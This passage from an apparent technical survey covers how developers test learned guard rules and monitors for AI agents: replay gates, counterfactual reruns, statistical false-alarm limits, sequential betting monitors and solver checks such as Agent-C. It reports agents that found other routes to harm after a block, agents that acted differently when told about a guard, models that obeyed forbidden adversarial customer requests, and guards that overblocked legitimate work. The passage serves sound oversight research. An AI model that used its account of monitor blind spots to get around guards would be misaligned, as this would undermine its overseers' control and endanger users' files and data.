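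A guard may pass without blocking the action that caused the harm, because coverage counts a failed trace as caught if the guard blocks any action in it. For example, a guard that blocked an unrelated deletion but allowed the one that destroyed the photographs would count as having caught that run.

The coverage threshold is also easy to meet when there are few failures to replay. With three or fewer failed traces, a rule meets it by blocking one action in one of them, and MetaAct's candidates typically had only two failed traces.

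The thresholds are looser than J, the score MetaAct uses to choose between versions of a rule. A guard exactly at all three thresholds would score ½ρ − 0.35, where ρ is the share of wasted steps it blocks. Its score would be negative if it blocked less than 70% of them.

### How well the gate predicts harm

Zhao and colleagues used candidate rules for ScienceWorld to test whether the gate's measurements predict harmful blocking in traces the gate had not used. The best single predictor was eff, with an AUROC of 0.966. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful candidate has a higher eff than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect. The figure is for eff alone, not the complete gate.

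| Held-out traces | Accepted candidates | Rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful blocking | 6.5% | 23.1% |
| Catastrophic blocking | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The differences are large, but the paper doesn't define "harmful" or "catastrophic" numerically or state what the percentages count. They may count blocked actions or traces. They are probably not shares of candidates, because the five learning runs that the paper analyses produced 112 candidates in total, and even one catastrophic rule among them would be 0.9%, well above 0.2%.

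The paper also gives two other rates of harm for accepted ScienceWorld candidates, 18.8% and 8.9%, without explaining the difference. The first could be 3 of 16 task types and the second 4 of 45 candidates. If so, all the figures could be correct, but they would measure different things. The 6.5% should not be read as the chance that an accepted rule is harmful.

The rejected group is also mixed. Most of the rules that MetaAct rejects blocked nothing in the failed traces, and such rules probably block little elsewhere. If most rejections here were also of this kind, the 23.1% understates the harm from candidates that the gate rejected for blocking too much.

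More importantly, the researchers also measured the harm by replay. The AUROC therefore shows that a guard that blocks many useful actions in one set of traces tends to do so in another set from the same simulation. This means overblocking is a stable property of a rule that a developer can detect in advance, but the AUROC doesn't show how an agent would perform with the guard switched on.

### Wrong labels and incomplete traces

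The gate rejected more candidates when the evidence was corrupted, either by the 30% label noise described earlier or by truncation, which removes parts of the traces. At 30% truncation, the gate accepted 54% of candidates, 10 percentage points fewer than with clean evidence. Of the accepted rules, 7.8% were harmful, a slightly lower share than with clean evidence.

The worked example helps explain why acceptance falls. Suppose there are ten failed and ten successful traces, and three in each group have the wrong label. Only seven of the traces labelled "failed" are then real failures. A guard that catches 40% of failures would catch 2.8 of these on average, so its coverage would be about 0.28, just below the threshold, if it blocked nothing in the three mislabelled successes. Three real failures are also labelled "successful", so any correct block in them counts as a false one. Truncation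 can also lower coverage, by removing the action that the guard would have blocked.

Rejecting too many rules is the safer error if the main concern is false blocks. That error is less safe for the deletion rule, because each good rule the gate rejects leaves a known danger unguarded.

Real labelling errors may also follow a pattern, for example when users approve every deletion in a certain folder out of habit. Unlike random noise, which weakens the evidence for a good rule, these consistent errors can make a bad rule look good.

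### The choice of traces

A rule can do well on one set of recorded runs and badly on another. *trajectory-judge* (2026) includes a rule that required an agent to use its tools in a set order. The rule caught all 50 runs with a wrong-tool fault and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But in another set of runs, produced by agents, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the paper's checker had passed. The agents had presumably done the work acceptably without following the prescribed order.

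The mix of safe and unsafe traces also affects the share of alarms that are false. Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec's coding rules on 191 traces, 91 of them unsafe. Dangerous runs are probably much rarer in ordinary work, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what the guard flags. If 1% of runs are dangerous, a guard that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of safe runs would produce about two false alarms for every dangerous run it catches.

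A developer testing the deletion rule would therefore want traces of the agent's normal work, including routine clean-up jobs, as well as traces of accidents. A collection of mostly accident traces would be little help in estimating how often the rule interferes with normal work.

### Agent Gym's automated checks

Agent Gym, a system from Google Cloud, starts from a single case that a person wants to correct. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, demonstrate it on an agent that processes invoices. An expert describes the mistake in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a rule with conditions such as "the vendor name equals X" or "the amount is above Y". A program then puts the rule through a series of checks:

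1. It checks that the rule has the required format, or schema.
2. It checks that the rule matches the case that prompted it. If not, the model broadens the conditions.
3. It runs the conditions on a sample of other stored cases. If any of them match, the model adds conditions to exclude them, such as a vendor name, an amount range or a service category.

The cycle repeats up to three times. If unwanted matches remain, the expert sees a warning with the proposed rule and decides what to do. Ordinary code runs the cycle, so the model cannot skip a check.

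The matching step is deterministic, as in MetaAct. Rules use a fixed set of 21 operators, including equality, text matching and numerical comparison, and a rule applies only if all its conditions are true. Agent Gym can therefore test a rule on old cases without running the invoice agent again.

When one of Agent Gym's learned rules matches a case, it corrects the agent's output after the agent has finished, rather than blocking an action. The system keeps the original output beside the corrected version. Some rules change a field to a fixed value. Others use a language model to work out the right value or to continue a process that the agent ended too early. For these rules, a test on stored cases shows which invoices the system would correct but not whether the corrections would be right.

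This design also makes many mistakes easier to reverse than the deletion rule does. A person can restore the original output for an invoice if nobody has acted on the corrected version, but restoring a deleted folder depends on having a backup.

The search for unwanted matches has a more basic weakness, because Omran and colleagues count every other stored case that matches as "collateral", even though some may contain the same mistake and need the same correction. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects an invoice because the hours worked appear on a second page. A good general rule would match every invoice with this layout. If the sample includes three such invoices from other vendors, the program treats them as collateral, and the model may add the first vendor's name to the rule to exclude them. The rule then passes all the checks but misses the same error on other vendors' invoices.

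MetaAct's coverage threshold favors broader rules, because a rule gets credit for catching other failures. Agent Gym tells the model to write conditions that cover similar future cases, but no step in the loop tests whether they do. A developer could add this test by holding back a few invoices with the same known error and requiring the final rule to match them.

The checks show that a rule is well formed, that it matches one case, and how many other cases in a sample it matches. They do not show that the rule is correct, although the paper's abstract describes a "programmatic safety loop that guarantees rule correctness before human approval". Omran and colleagues report no measured accuracy for the rules and have built the system for only one kind of work, so readers cannot tell how often the loop produces a good rule.

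### What the agent would have done next

Replay shows which recorded actions a guard would have blocked. Its main limit is that it cannot show what the agent would have done next. After a block, the agent receives an error message and chooses another action, but the rest of the recorded trace comes from a run without the block.

This affects even the simple counts in the replay gate. MetaAct computes a verdict for every action in a trace, including those after the first block. If the guard had been active, the agent might never have taken the later actions. Ten blocks in a recorded run could mean ten interruptions in practice, or only one if the agent switched to a better plan after the first block.

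The MetaAct experiments show how much guarded runs can differ from unguarded ones. In 20 ScienceWorld episodes, agents took 220 actions without the learned guard and 625 with it. Many unguarded runs ended within one or two steps of a wrong "focus" action. The guard therefore did much of its work in later parts of the task that the unguarded runs had often not reached, so replaying those runs could not have tested it there.

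Collecting more unguarded traces does not solve the problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) argues that such traces may not be enough to determine how well a guard will work once blocking changes what the agent proposes. For example, two coding agents could produce identical traces without a guard but respond differently when a guard blocks a deletion. The first lists the folder and asks the user what to do, while the second puts the same deletion in a script. The guard would protect the user's files from only the first agent.

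The effect of blocking a correct action also varies. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guards against malicious instructions, points out that after a block an agent may still reach the outcome the user authorised, or may fail to. A false block in replay could therefore mean a brief delay or a failed task.

### Rerunning only the blocked runs

Developers can fill part of this gap by restarting the agent from the point where the guard first intervenes. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, a different group from the MetaAct team, work out when this is necessary. They divide recorded runs into three groups:

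- If the guard would have allowed every action, the recorded outcome still holds.
- If the guard would have ended the run, the developer has to decide how to value that outcome, for example by counting it as a failed task with no further harm.
- If the guard would have refused an action and let the agent try again, the trace cannot show the outcome. The developer needs closely matching cases, new runs, or an estimate of the best and worst possible results.

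These conclusions assume that nothing else about the system changes and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it expects the guard.

For runs that the guard would have ended, the log must record when any harm occurred. Suppose a run has four actions and the guard would have stopped it at the third. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the guard would have prevented it. In a test on 300 runs, logging harm at each step let the researchers show with 95% confidence that harm under such a guard was at most 6.4%. Without that information, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%.

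To test guards that let the agent try again, the researchers recorded 7,200 runs of a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated so that mistakes do no damage outside it. A second model scored the risk of each command, and the guards refused commands above a certain score, with guard 2 stricter than guard 1. The researchers decided in advance to approve a guard only if they could show with 95% confidence that no more than 25% of runs caused harm and at least 37% completed the task.

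| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one block | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate if each block ended the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harm rate after rerunning blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision in live runs | Reject | Approve |

Despite its size, the log alone was not enough to make either decision. The range was wider for the stricter guard because more of its runs contained a block, leaving more of them with an unknown ending.

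The estimated harm rates were too low for both guards because they were based on the assumption that every block ended the danger. After some refusals, the agent evidently found another way to cause harm. If the researchers had relied on these estimates, they would have approved guard 1, which failed the live test. Someone who replayed the deletion rule and counted each blocked deletion as a saved folder would make the same mistaken assumption.

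The reruns gave results close to the live ones and led to the same two decisions. The software had saved the state of the sandbox before every high-risk command, so the researchers could restore that state, apply the guard and let the agent continue. The reruns took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. However, the researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards, and their figure does not include the agent calls used to produce the original log.

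This method works only if the developer can restore the situation accurately. A developer can easily restore a folder from a copy, but can't easily undo an email that has reached a customer. Yue Zhao and colleagues tested agents built on one family of open-weight models, in a coding sandbox and a simulated airline booking service. None of the agents were trying to evade the guard.

Recorded runs also become less useful when the system changes. When the researchers switched to a new model, it reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so replay could not determine the outcome of any of them. The agent also behaved differently when told about the guard, abandoning more runs than replay had predicted. This matters for systems such as Meta-Policy Reflexion that put learned rules in the prompt as well as checking actions, because the prompt may change what the agent does before the guard blocks anything.

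Replay is also limited when a developer wants to loosen an existing rule. If a guard has been blocking the deletion of build folders, the traces don't show what happens after such a deletion. Replay can show that a new exception would allow the command, but not whether the result would be harmless. Yue Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording runs under the most permissive guard that is still safe, then replaying them against stricter ones.

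### Predicting the outcome instead

When a good model of the environment exists, a system can test a rule by predicting what would happen if the rule took effect. *REINS* (2026) does this for highway driving. It simulates the seconds after a proposed rule takes effect and accepts the rule only if every safety condition holds throughout the simulation. In 1,000 episodes, the system handled about 39,000 proposals. It accepted 79.9%, rejected 18.0% because of the predicted outcome, and rejected 2.1% because they had the wrong format.

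Most of the accepted proposals repeated rules the system already had, and only 57 were new. In a manual review, the researchers judged 54 of the 57 to be consistent with driving guidelines. The other three were too specific and never applied again. Episodes in which a new rule applied had a collision rate of 5.4%, compared with 5.8% for the rest, so the new rules showed no sign of making driving more dangerous. REINS also checks each action again just before carrying it out, so these results depend on both that check and the acceptance test.

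Driving suits this approach because a car's movement over the next few seconds is fairly predictable. A coding agent's response to a refused deletion is much harder to simulate, so rerunning the agent from a saved state is usually more practical.

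## How much evidence a clean test gives

Suppose a developer changes the deletion rule to allow deleting build folders, replays it on 20 successful runs and finds no false blocks. The revised rule may be harmless, or it may still block correct work in cases the 20 runs don't include. A short calculation shows how often that could happen.

### The limit after a clean test

Let p be the chance that a run of ordinary work contains at least one false block. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another, the chance that all n runs are clean is

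(1 − p)ⁿ

A guard with a p of 20% would get through 20 runs cleanly only about 1% of the time, so the test is good evidence against a rate that high. A guard with a p of 10% would do so 12% of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

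p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 20 clean runs it is about 14%.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For 20 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation. The 95% means that a developer who always tested rules this way would get a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. It does not mean that a particular rule has a 95% chance of being safe.

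To show a false-block rate below 10%, a developer needs 29 runs with no false blocks or 46 runs with one. MetaAct's replay gate does not adjust for sample size. If its limit on blocks in successful traces is measured per trace, a rule that wrongly blocks something in 2 of 20 traces would pass at exactly 10%, although its true rate could be as high as 28%.

### Counting runs instead of actions

Counting actions instead of runs does not give stronger evidence about a whole run. The 20 runs might contain 600 actions, and if all 600 are clean, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the chance of a false block per action. In a run of 30 independent actions, a 0.5% chance at each action adds up to a 14% chance for the run, which is the figure the developer started with.

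Actions in the same run are also rarely independent. An agent that rebuilds a project 15 times may delete the same folder 15 times. A guard that allows the first deletion will probably allow the rest, so those 15 deletions test the rule on only one case. Repeated runs of the same task have a similar problem.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) covers monitors that compute a risk score from a language model's internal activity and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Gao uses the formula above to calculate how many independent harmless cases a threshold needs, counting ten attempts at the same task as one case. One experiment with web agents had only 23 such cases. Even with no false alarms in 23 cases, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 12%, so the system set no threshold when the required limit was 10%. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms,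 but Gao does not count this as a success.

### Testing many candidates

The calculation so far is for a single rule. Suppose instead that a language model writes 23 candidates, the number of ScienceWorld constraints in MetaAct, and that each actually has a false-block rate of 10%. Each candidate has a 12% chance of passing 20 runs cleanly, so on average nearly three will. If the developer keeps only those, every rule kept will have a perfect test record but will still interfere with about one run in ten.

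The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. For 23 candidates and a 10% limit, the number of clean runs must satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05/23) / ln(0.9) = 58.2

so each candidate needs 59. For a 1% limit, the requirement rises from 299 to 611. The developer can then be 95% confident that every rule that passes meets the limit, even if the candidates tend to make the same mistakes.

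If all the candidates are meant for the same kind of work, one set of 59 runs can test them all. MetaAct's rules are for different types of task, so each would need its own set, for a total of 1,357 clean runs. The number of clean runs each candidate needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each of the 112 candidates that MetaAct produced over five learning runs would need 74.

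A more general method, Learn-Then-Test, treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test and corrects for the number of tests. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses it to test 200 possible thresholds in a fixed order. If a developer chooses the order in advance and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 5% error level.

These corrections do not cover a candidate that a model has rewritten to pass the same test, as happens in MetaAct's search. A clean replay after such a rewrite shows that the model fixed the known errors, but the developer needs new runs to estimate how many others remain. AutoSpec's held-out scores avoid this problem.

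### How little evidence MetaAct has

MetaAct's candidates had a median of two failed episodes each. By the same formula, applied to misses, a rule that catches both might catch as few as 22% of similar failures. Even 22% is optimistic, because the model wrote the rule after seeing failures from the same training traces.

There is also little evidence about false blocks. On ScienceWorld, removing the gate's limit on blocks in successful runs did not change its results, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the small number of successful runs for comparison. Live use added little evidence because only 2 of the 23 ScienceWorld rules were used at least four times, the point at which MetaAct can retire an accepted rule that performs poorly. Retiring rules this way played no part in the reported results.

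Success rates collected during use can also mislead. In a WebShop experiment with written lessons, the system discarded a lesson after three uses unless the agent had succeeded in at least half of them. The agent's overall success rate was 22%, so a lesson with no effect would have about a 12% chance of two or more successes in three uses. Every lesson that survived this first check would have a recorded success rate of at least 67%, including those that were just lucky.

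Zhao and colleagues warn about this selection effect, citing a surviving lesson that succeeded in four of six uses. A fairer estimate of a lesson's success rate would count only its uses after the decision to keep it. The same applies to a guard that a developer keeps because it has caused few complaints. The check may also have discarded useful lessons. The average score rose by 3.3 points when the system kept its original lessons throughout and by 0.08 points when it kept replacing them, although neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

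### When the model, tools or workload change

The upper limit applies only if future runs resemble the tested ones. A new model may delete files with different commands, and a new tool may move folders where the guard cannot detect them. The workload may also change, and tests on software projects give little evidence about how the rule will work when the agent starts organising photographs. In each case the old clean runs no longer support the limit, and the developer needs new ones.

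Gao found a large gap between calibration and testing on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. A false alarm here means that the monitor flagged at least one harmless attempt among ten at the same task, so these are not per-run rates.

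Some changes matter much less than others. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different fields in an agent's tool calls, aiming to keep violations below 2%. In 24 tests on tools left out of calibration, the highest violation rate was 1.5%. But when a threshold calibrated on attacks that repeated text word for word was used against attacks that didn't, the violation rate rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced it to 0.06% or less.

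*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run level of risk without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. This is useful when the workload changes, but the long-run average can stay acceptable despite a burst of false blocks just after a change. The method also needs feedback on its errors, so someone would have to find out which blocks were wrong.

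### False-alarm limits in other agent monitors

Developers can set a monitor's threshold to meet a chosen false-alarm limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compares two guarantees that the limit will be met. Control in expectation keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over the sets of calibration runs a developer might have collected, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that allows too many false alarms. Control with high probability keeps the rate below the limit for all but a small share of those sets, but typically needs more data.

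Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a run's risk score exceeds the highest score among n harmless runs. Nine harmless runs are enough to keep the false-alarm rate to 10% on average, but keeping it to 10% with 95% confidence takes 29. The stronger guarantee is more useful for a guard that someone will install once and leave in place, because its users rely on one threshold, not the average of many.

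A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate because it never raises an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns when an agent's run is likely to fail, had a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%. Of 48 trained versions, 25 raised no alert on any test run. Successful runs had often reached the monitor's highest risk level during calibration, so no permitted threshold could flag that level. The system did better on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where one setting caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, though another exceeded the limit, at 11.2%.

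Gao's results show the same weakness. One monitor on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.92, but when its threshold was set to allow at most 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

### Learn then Bet

Most of these methods take an existing monitor and choose a threshold for it. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rules in a form suited to a statistical guarantee. Its monitor decides whether to interrupt a whole run, for example because the agent is stuck, whereas the guards described earlier block individual actions. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

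The monitor evaluates predicates at each step, such as "this tool call failed" or "the agent has taken this action before". A rule joins one or more predicates with AND, and the monitor joins the rules with OR, so it fires at a step if every predicate in at least one rule is true. Chen and colleagues call this an OR-of-AND monitor. AutoSpec's final network rule has the same structure.

The system tracks the share of steps so far at which the monitor has fired. One firing does not stop the run, because successful agents also repeat actions and encounter errors. To learn rules, the system searches complete traces with known outcomes for rules whose firing share stays low throughout successful runs and high throughout failed ones.

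For each successful trace, it takes the highest value that the share reaches during a monitoring window. For each failed trace, it takes the lowest. It then sets aside a permitted fraction of exceptions in each group and measures the gap:

gap = L − U

Here U is the highest remaining value among the successes and L is the lowest among the failures. A search program adds and removes rules and predicates to widen the gap, concentrating on the traces that limit it. In the paper's experiment, the permitted exceptions were 10% of successes and 60% of failures. The best monitor had a U of 0.68 and an L of 0.88, and the system used the midpoint, 0.78, as its reference level p.

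### Deciding during an unfinished run

When a new run begins, the system knows only the steps taken so far. It keeps a running measure of evidence, E, which starts at 1. After each step it multiplies E by

exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))

where X is 1 if the monitor fired and 0 if it did not, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. The name "bet" comes from reading E as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the monitor will fire more often than p. The system stops the run when E reaches 1/α. In the experiment α was 0.01, so E had to reach 100.

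With the experiment's settings, each firing multiplies E by about 1.065 and each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.768, so it takes more than four firings to make up for one quiet step. Even if the monitor fires at every step, E does not reach 100 until step 73. The method can therefore save the cost of a hopeless run, but it could not stop an agent from deleting a folder at step 5.

Suppose that at every step of a successful run, the chance of a firing, given everything so far, is at most p. Then the expected value of E never rises above 1, and the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check E after every step and still keep the chance of a false alarm during the run at or below α.

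Chen and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires the average of these chances over the run so far to stay at or below p throughout the window in all but a fraction ε₀ of successful runs. The false-alarm rate is then at most α + ε₀, which would be 11% if α were 0.01 and ε₀ were 0.1.

The paper also bounds the chance of missing a failure, which falls as the monitor fires more often above the reference level and as the run gets longer. Lowering α reduces false alarms, but raising an alarm takes more evidence, so the monitor catches fewer failures.

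### What the guarantee assumes

The 11% figure applies if the developer already knows how often the monitor will fire in future successful runs. In practice the system estimates this from the traces it learned from. The paper's main theorem adds allowances for that estimate, and does so without setting aside a separate group of traces for calibration. It relies on two main assumptions:

- **Exchangeability.** Within the successful runs, and separately within the failed ones, the order of past and future runs must carry no information. Runs may depend on one another, but a systematic change between the training runs and the next run breaks the guarantee. A new model or workload could easily cause such a change.
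- **Stability.** Replacing some training traces with comparable ones must rarely cause a large change in how often the learned monitor is expected to fire. The rules themselves may change as long as their behaviour stays similar.

The developer must also finalize the list of predicates before looking at the training traces, and the order of the traces must not affect what the system learns.

Stability is hard to take for granted when a program searches through many thousands of rule sets. Small samples are a further difficulty. The theorem's false-alarm limit has a part that comes from learning and a part that comes from betting. Under ideal conditions, with perfect stability and an unlimited supply of comparable runs, the paper's simplified formula for the learning part becomes

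ε₀ + √((1 + ln(2/β)) / (2n₀))

where n₀ is the number of successful training runs and 1 − β is the confidence level. The experiment had 34 such runs. At 95% confidence the formula gives 36%, before adding the betting part. Bringing it down to 15% would take about 940 successful runs. The paper's exact formula gives a lower limit than this simplified one, but Chen and colleagues report only the observed false-alarm rate for their experiment.

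They also checked their proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. AI agents wrote the Lean proofs, and a second program, Comparator, confirmed that they proved the stated theorems without extra assumptions. The researchers compared the statements in Lean with those in the paper. These checks are strong evidence that the guarantee follows from its assumptions, but Lean cannot show that real agent runs are exchangeable, that the learned monitor is stable or that the outcome labels are right.

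### Results on coding tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent must fix reported problems in real software projects. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. The researchers used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation, with 5,356 predicates to choose from, half of them negations of the other half. The monitor could stop a run only from step 50 onwards.

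| | Learning runs | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs stopped | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Failed runs stopped | 46 of 146 (31.5%) | 29 of 98 (29.6%) |
| Tokens saved | 38.8% | 34.5% |

The monitor caught a similar share of failures in both groups, but its false-alarm rate was much higher in the evaluation runs. With only 22 successful runs, the difference could be chance. By the same kind of calculation as before, 3 false alarms in 22 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 32%, so the experiment was too small to show whether the monitor met an 11% limit.

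The success rate among runs that the monitor allowed to finish rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks, 19 instead of 22. The percentage rose because the monitor stopped many more failures than successes. That may be worthwhile for someone paying for tokens, if another agent can retry the stopped tasks.

The final monitor had seven rules built from ten predicates. Some describe obvious trouble, such as at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Another fires when the agent has repeated very few actions, which is hardly a warning sign by itself.

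Two of the evaluation runs show that the monitor can stop a run that would have succeeded along with one that would have failed. In the failing run, the agent kept trying to edit text it could not find in the file. In the other, the agent had already changed the relevant file permissions and would have succeeded. The monitor fired at every step of both runs up to step 73, so the evidence against them was identical and the monitor stopped both at the same point.

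## Proving properties of rules with formal checks

In a formal check, the developer describes the rules and the agent's situation in logic, and a program checks every case the description allows. The result has no margin of error for those cases, but it applies to the real agent only as far as the description is accurate. Clean test runs, by comparison, can only put an upper limit on a rule's error rate, and only for work similar to the tests.

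### How a solver proves something

The program is often a solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. If it finds some, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver prints them as an example. If it can show that none exist, the formula is unsatisfiable. It may also run out of time without determining either.

To prove that a statement always holds, a developer asks the solver for a case where it fails. Suppose a guard blocks the deletion of any folder with more than 100 files, and the developer wants to be sure that it protects every folder with more than 500. The solver looks for a number that satisfies

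files > 500 ∧ ¬(files > 100)

The solver finds no number of files for which the guard fails, so the guard protects every folder the property covers. Tests could not establish this by trying every possible number of files. If the guard's limit were 1,000 instead, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a folder with 700 files.

### Four questions about a set of rules

Let b₁ be the condition under which rule 1 blocks an action, and b₂ the corresponding condition for rule 2. A developer can then ask four questions.

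| Question | What the solver looks for | If no such case exists |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule 1 ever fire? | A case where b₁ is true | Rule 1 is dead |
| Does rule 1 make rule 2 redundant? | A case where b₂ is true and b₁ is false | Rule 2 adds nothing |
| Do the rules conflict? | A case where the rules require an action and also block it | The rules are consistent |
| Can the agent still reach its goal? | A sequence of allowed actions that ends at the goal | The rules trap the agent |

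Replay cannot show that a rule can never fire, because a rule that blocks nothing in the recorded traces may still apply to other cases. A solver can show that no possible case meets the rule's conditions. For example, a rule that blocks deleting a folder if it is empty and contains photographs can never fire.

A rule against deleting non-empty folders without a backup is redundant if another rule forbids deleting any folder without one. The redundancy does no harm at first, but someone who later loosens the narrower rule will be puzzled when nothing changes. This could easily happen with learned rules, because many of them may accumulate for a single task.

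Two rules that only block actions cannot contradict each other, because an action runs only if both allow it. For a conflict to occur, at least one rule must require an action. For example, "After writing a file, read it back" conflicts with "Never read files in the payroll folder" when the agent writes a file in that folder.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a solver to run similar checks on software requirements. The checks look for inconsistent sets of requirements and for requirements whose trigger can never occur. In a published specification for hemodialysis, the audits flagged 2 of 64 requirements as redundant.

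### A worked example: the full disk

An agent might learn two rules that look sensible, "Back up a folder before deleting it" and "Do not write to a full disk." If backups go to the same disk as the folder, deleting the folder frees space, and the agent's only other actions read files, then what the agent may do depends only on whether the disk is full and whether the folder has been backed up.

| Disk full? | Folder backed up? | Back up | Delete |
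|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Allowed | Blocked |
| No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| Yes | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |

When the disk is full and there is no backup, the agent cannot make a backup, because that would write to the disk, and it cannot delete the folder, because there is no backup. Reading files changes neither condition. Because the table covers every combination, this proves that no sequence of allowed actions can free any space from this state.

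The other three questions would not reveal the problem. Each rule can fire, neither makes the other redundant, and the rules never require an action they block. An agent that does nothing obeys both. Replay would show at most a blocked deletion, and only if one of the traces included a full disk.

One repair is to allow backups to a second disk. The agent can then back up the folder there, delete the original and free the space. Another is to exempt folders that a build tool can recreate, but this helps only if the disk contains such folders. After either change, the developer has to run the check again.

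The proof also depends on how the developer describes each action. If the developer leaves out that a backup writes to the disk, the table will show "Allowed" where it should show "Blocked", and the check will report a way out that does not exist.

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the table's size, and 20 facts give more than a million rows. Developers therefore use a solver for the search, or a model checker, which is a program that explores every situation the agent could reach.

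### Agent-C: enforcing the order of actions

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use a solver while the agent is working. Their system, Agent-C, enforces temporal rules, which are rules about the order of actions. In its language, the deletion rule could look like this:

```
before(
  delete(folder=f), True,
  r:list(folder=g),
  f == g && output(r) == ""
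)
```

Agent-C's rules can refer to the results of earlier calls, so they can require an agent to list a folder and receive an empty result before deleting that folder. MetaAct's form cannot express the condition that the folder be empty. Agent-C's rules can also refer to the current state of a tool, such as the payment method on an order.

Agent-C translates the rules into a logical formula Ψ. It translates the trace so far, with the proposed action added at the end, into a formula T. It then asks a solver called Z3 whether

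T ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable. If so, there is at least one way to complete the run without breaking a rule, and the action may go ahead.

The test requires only that some possible continuation obey the rules. Requiring every continuation to obey them would be too strict, because an agent could always misbehave later. The test also handles rules about the future, such as a rule that an agent must close every file it opens. Just after the agent opens a file, the formula is still satisfiable because the agent can close the file later. If the agent tries to finish before closing it, the formula becomes unsatisfiable and Agent-C records that the run ended in an error.

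This test would not catch the full-disk trap. Stopping is a legal way to complete the run, so the formula stays satisfiable even though the agent can no longer do its job.

When the solver rejects an action, the model has to produce another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the point where the model began writing the call and generate a different one. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. Either way, a call runs only if the solver reports that the formula is satisfiable, so if the solver reaches its two-minute limit, Agent-C blocks the call even if it breaks no rule.

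Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace obeys the rules, it still obeys them after Agent-C lets another tool call through. They also prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules. The second theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error, because the agent may not yet have taken a required action, such as closing a file. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during the run.

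The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The table shows how often agents with no guard obeyed the policy.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Adversarial retail | Adversarial airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
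| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 35.3% | 70.6% | 84.3% |

With Agent-C, every figure was 100%. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84.1% on the ordinary retail tasks and 79.3% on the airline tasks, using the same policies written in its own language. Ordinary tasks with that model took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 for an agent with no guard.

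The theorems predict the 100% result, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The paper does not say whether the researchers judged the finished traces by the same formulas that Agent-C enforced. Their measure of harm is more independent, because they listed by hand the calls that would achieve each malicious customer's goal. No agent with Agent-C made those calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard made them in 29.4% of the adversarial retail tasks. The theorems do not cover harm, so the harm result comes from ordinary testing. By the calculation used for clean runs, no harm in 34 independent tasks would put an upper limit of about 8% on the rate of harm.

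### Soteria: checking the plan first

Checking actions one at a time can leave an agent with no way to continue, because earlier actions may have ruled out the alternatives by the time the guard blocks a call. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a complete plan, which the system checks before the agent calls any tool.

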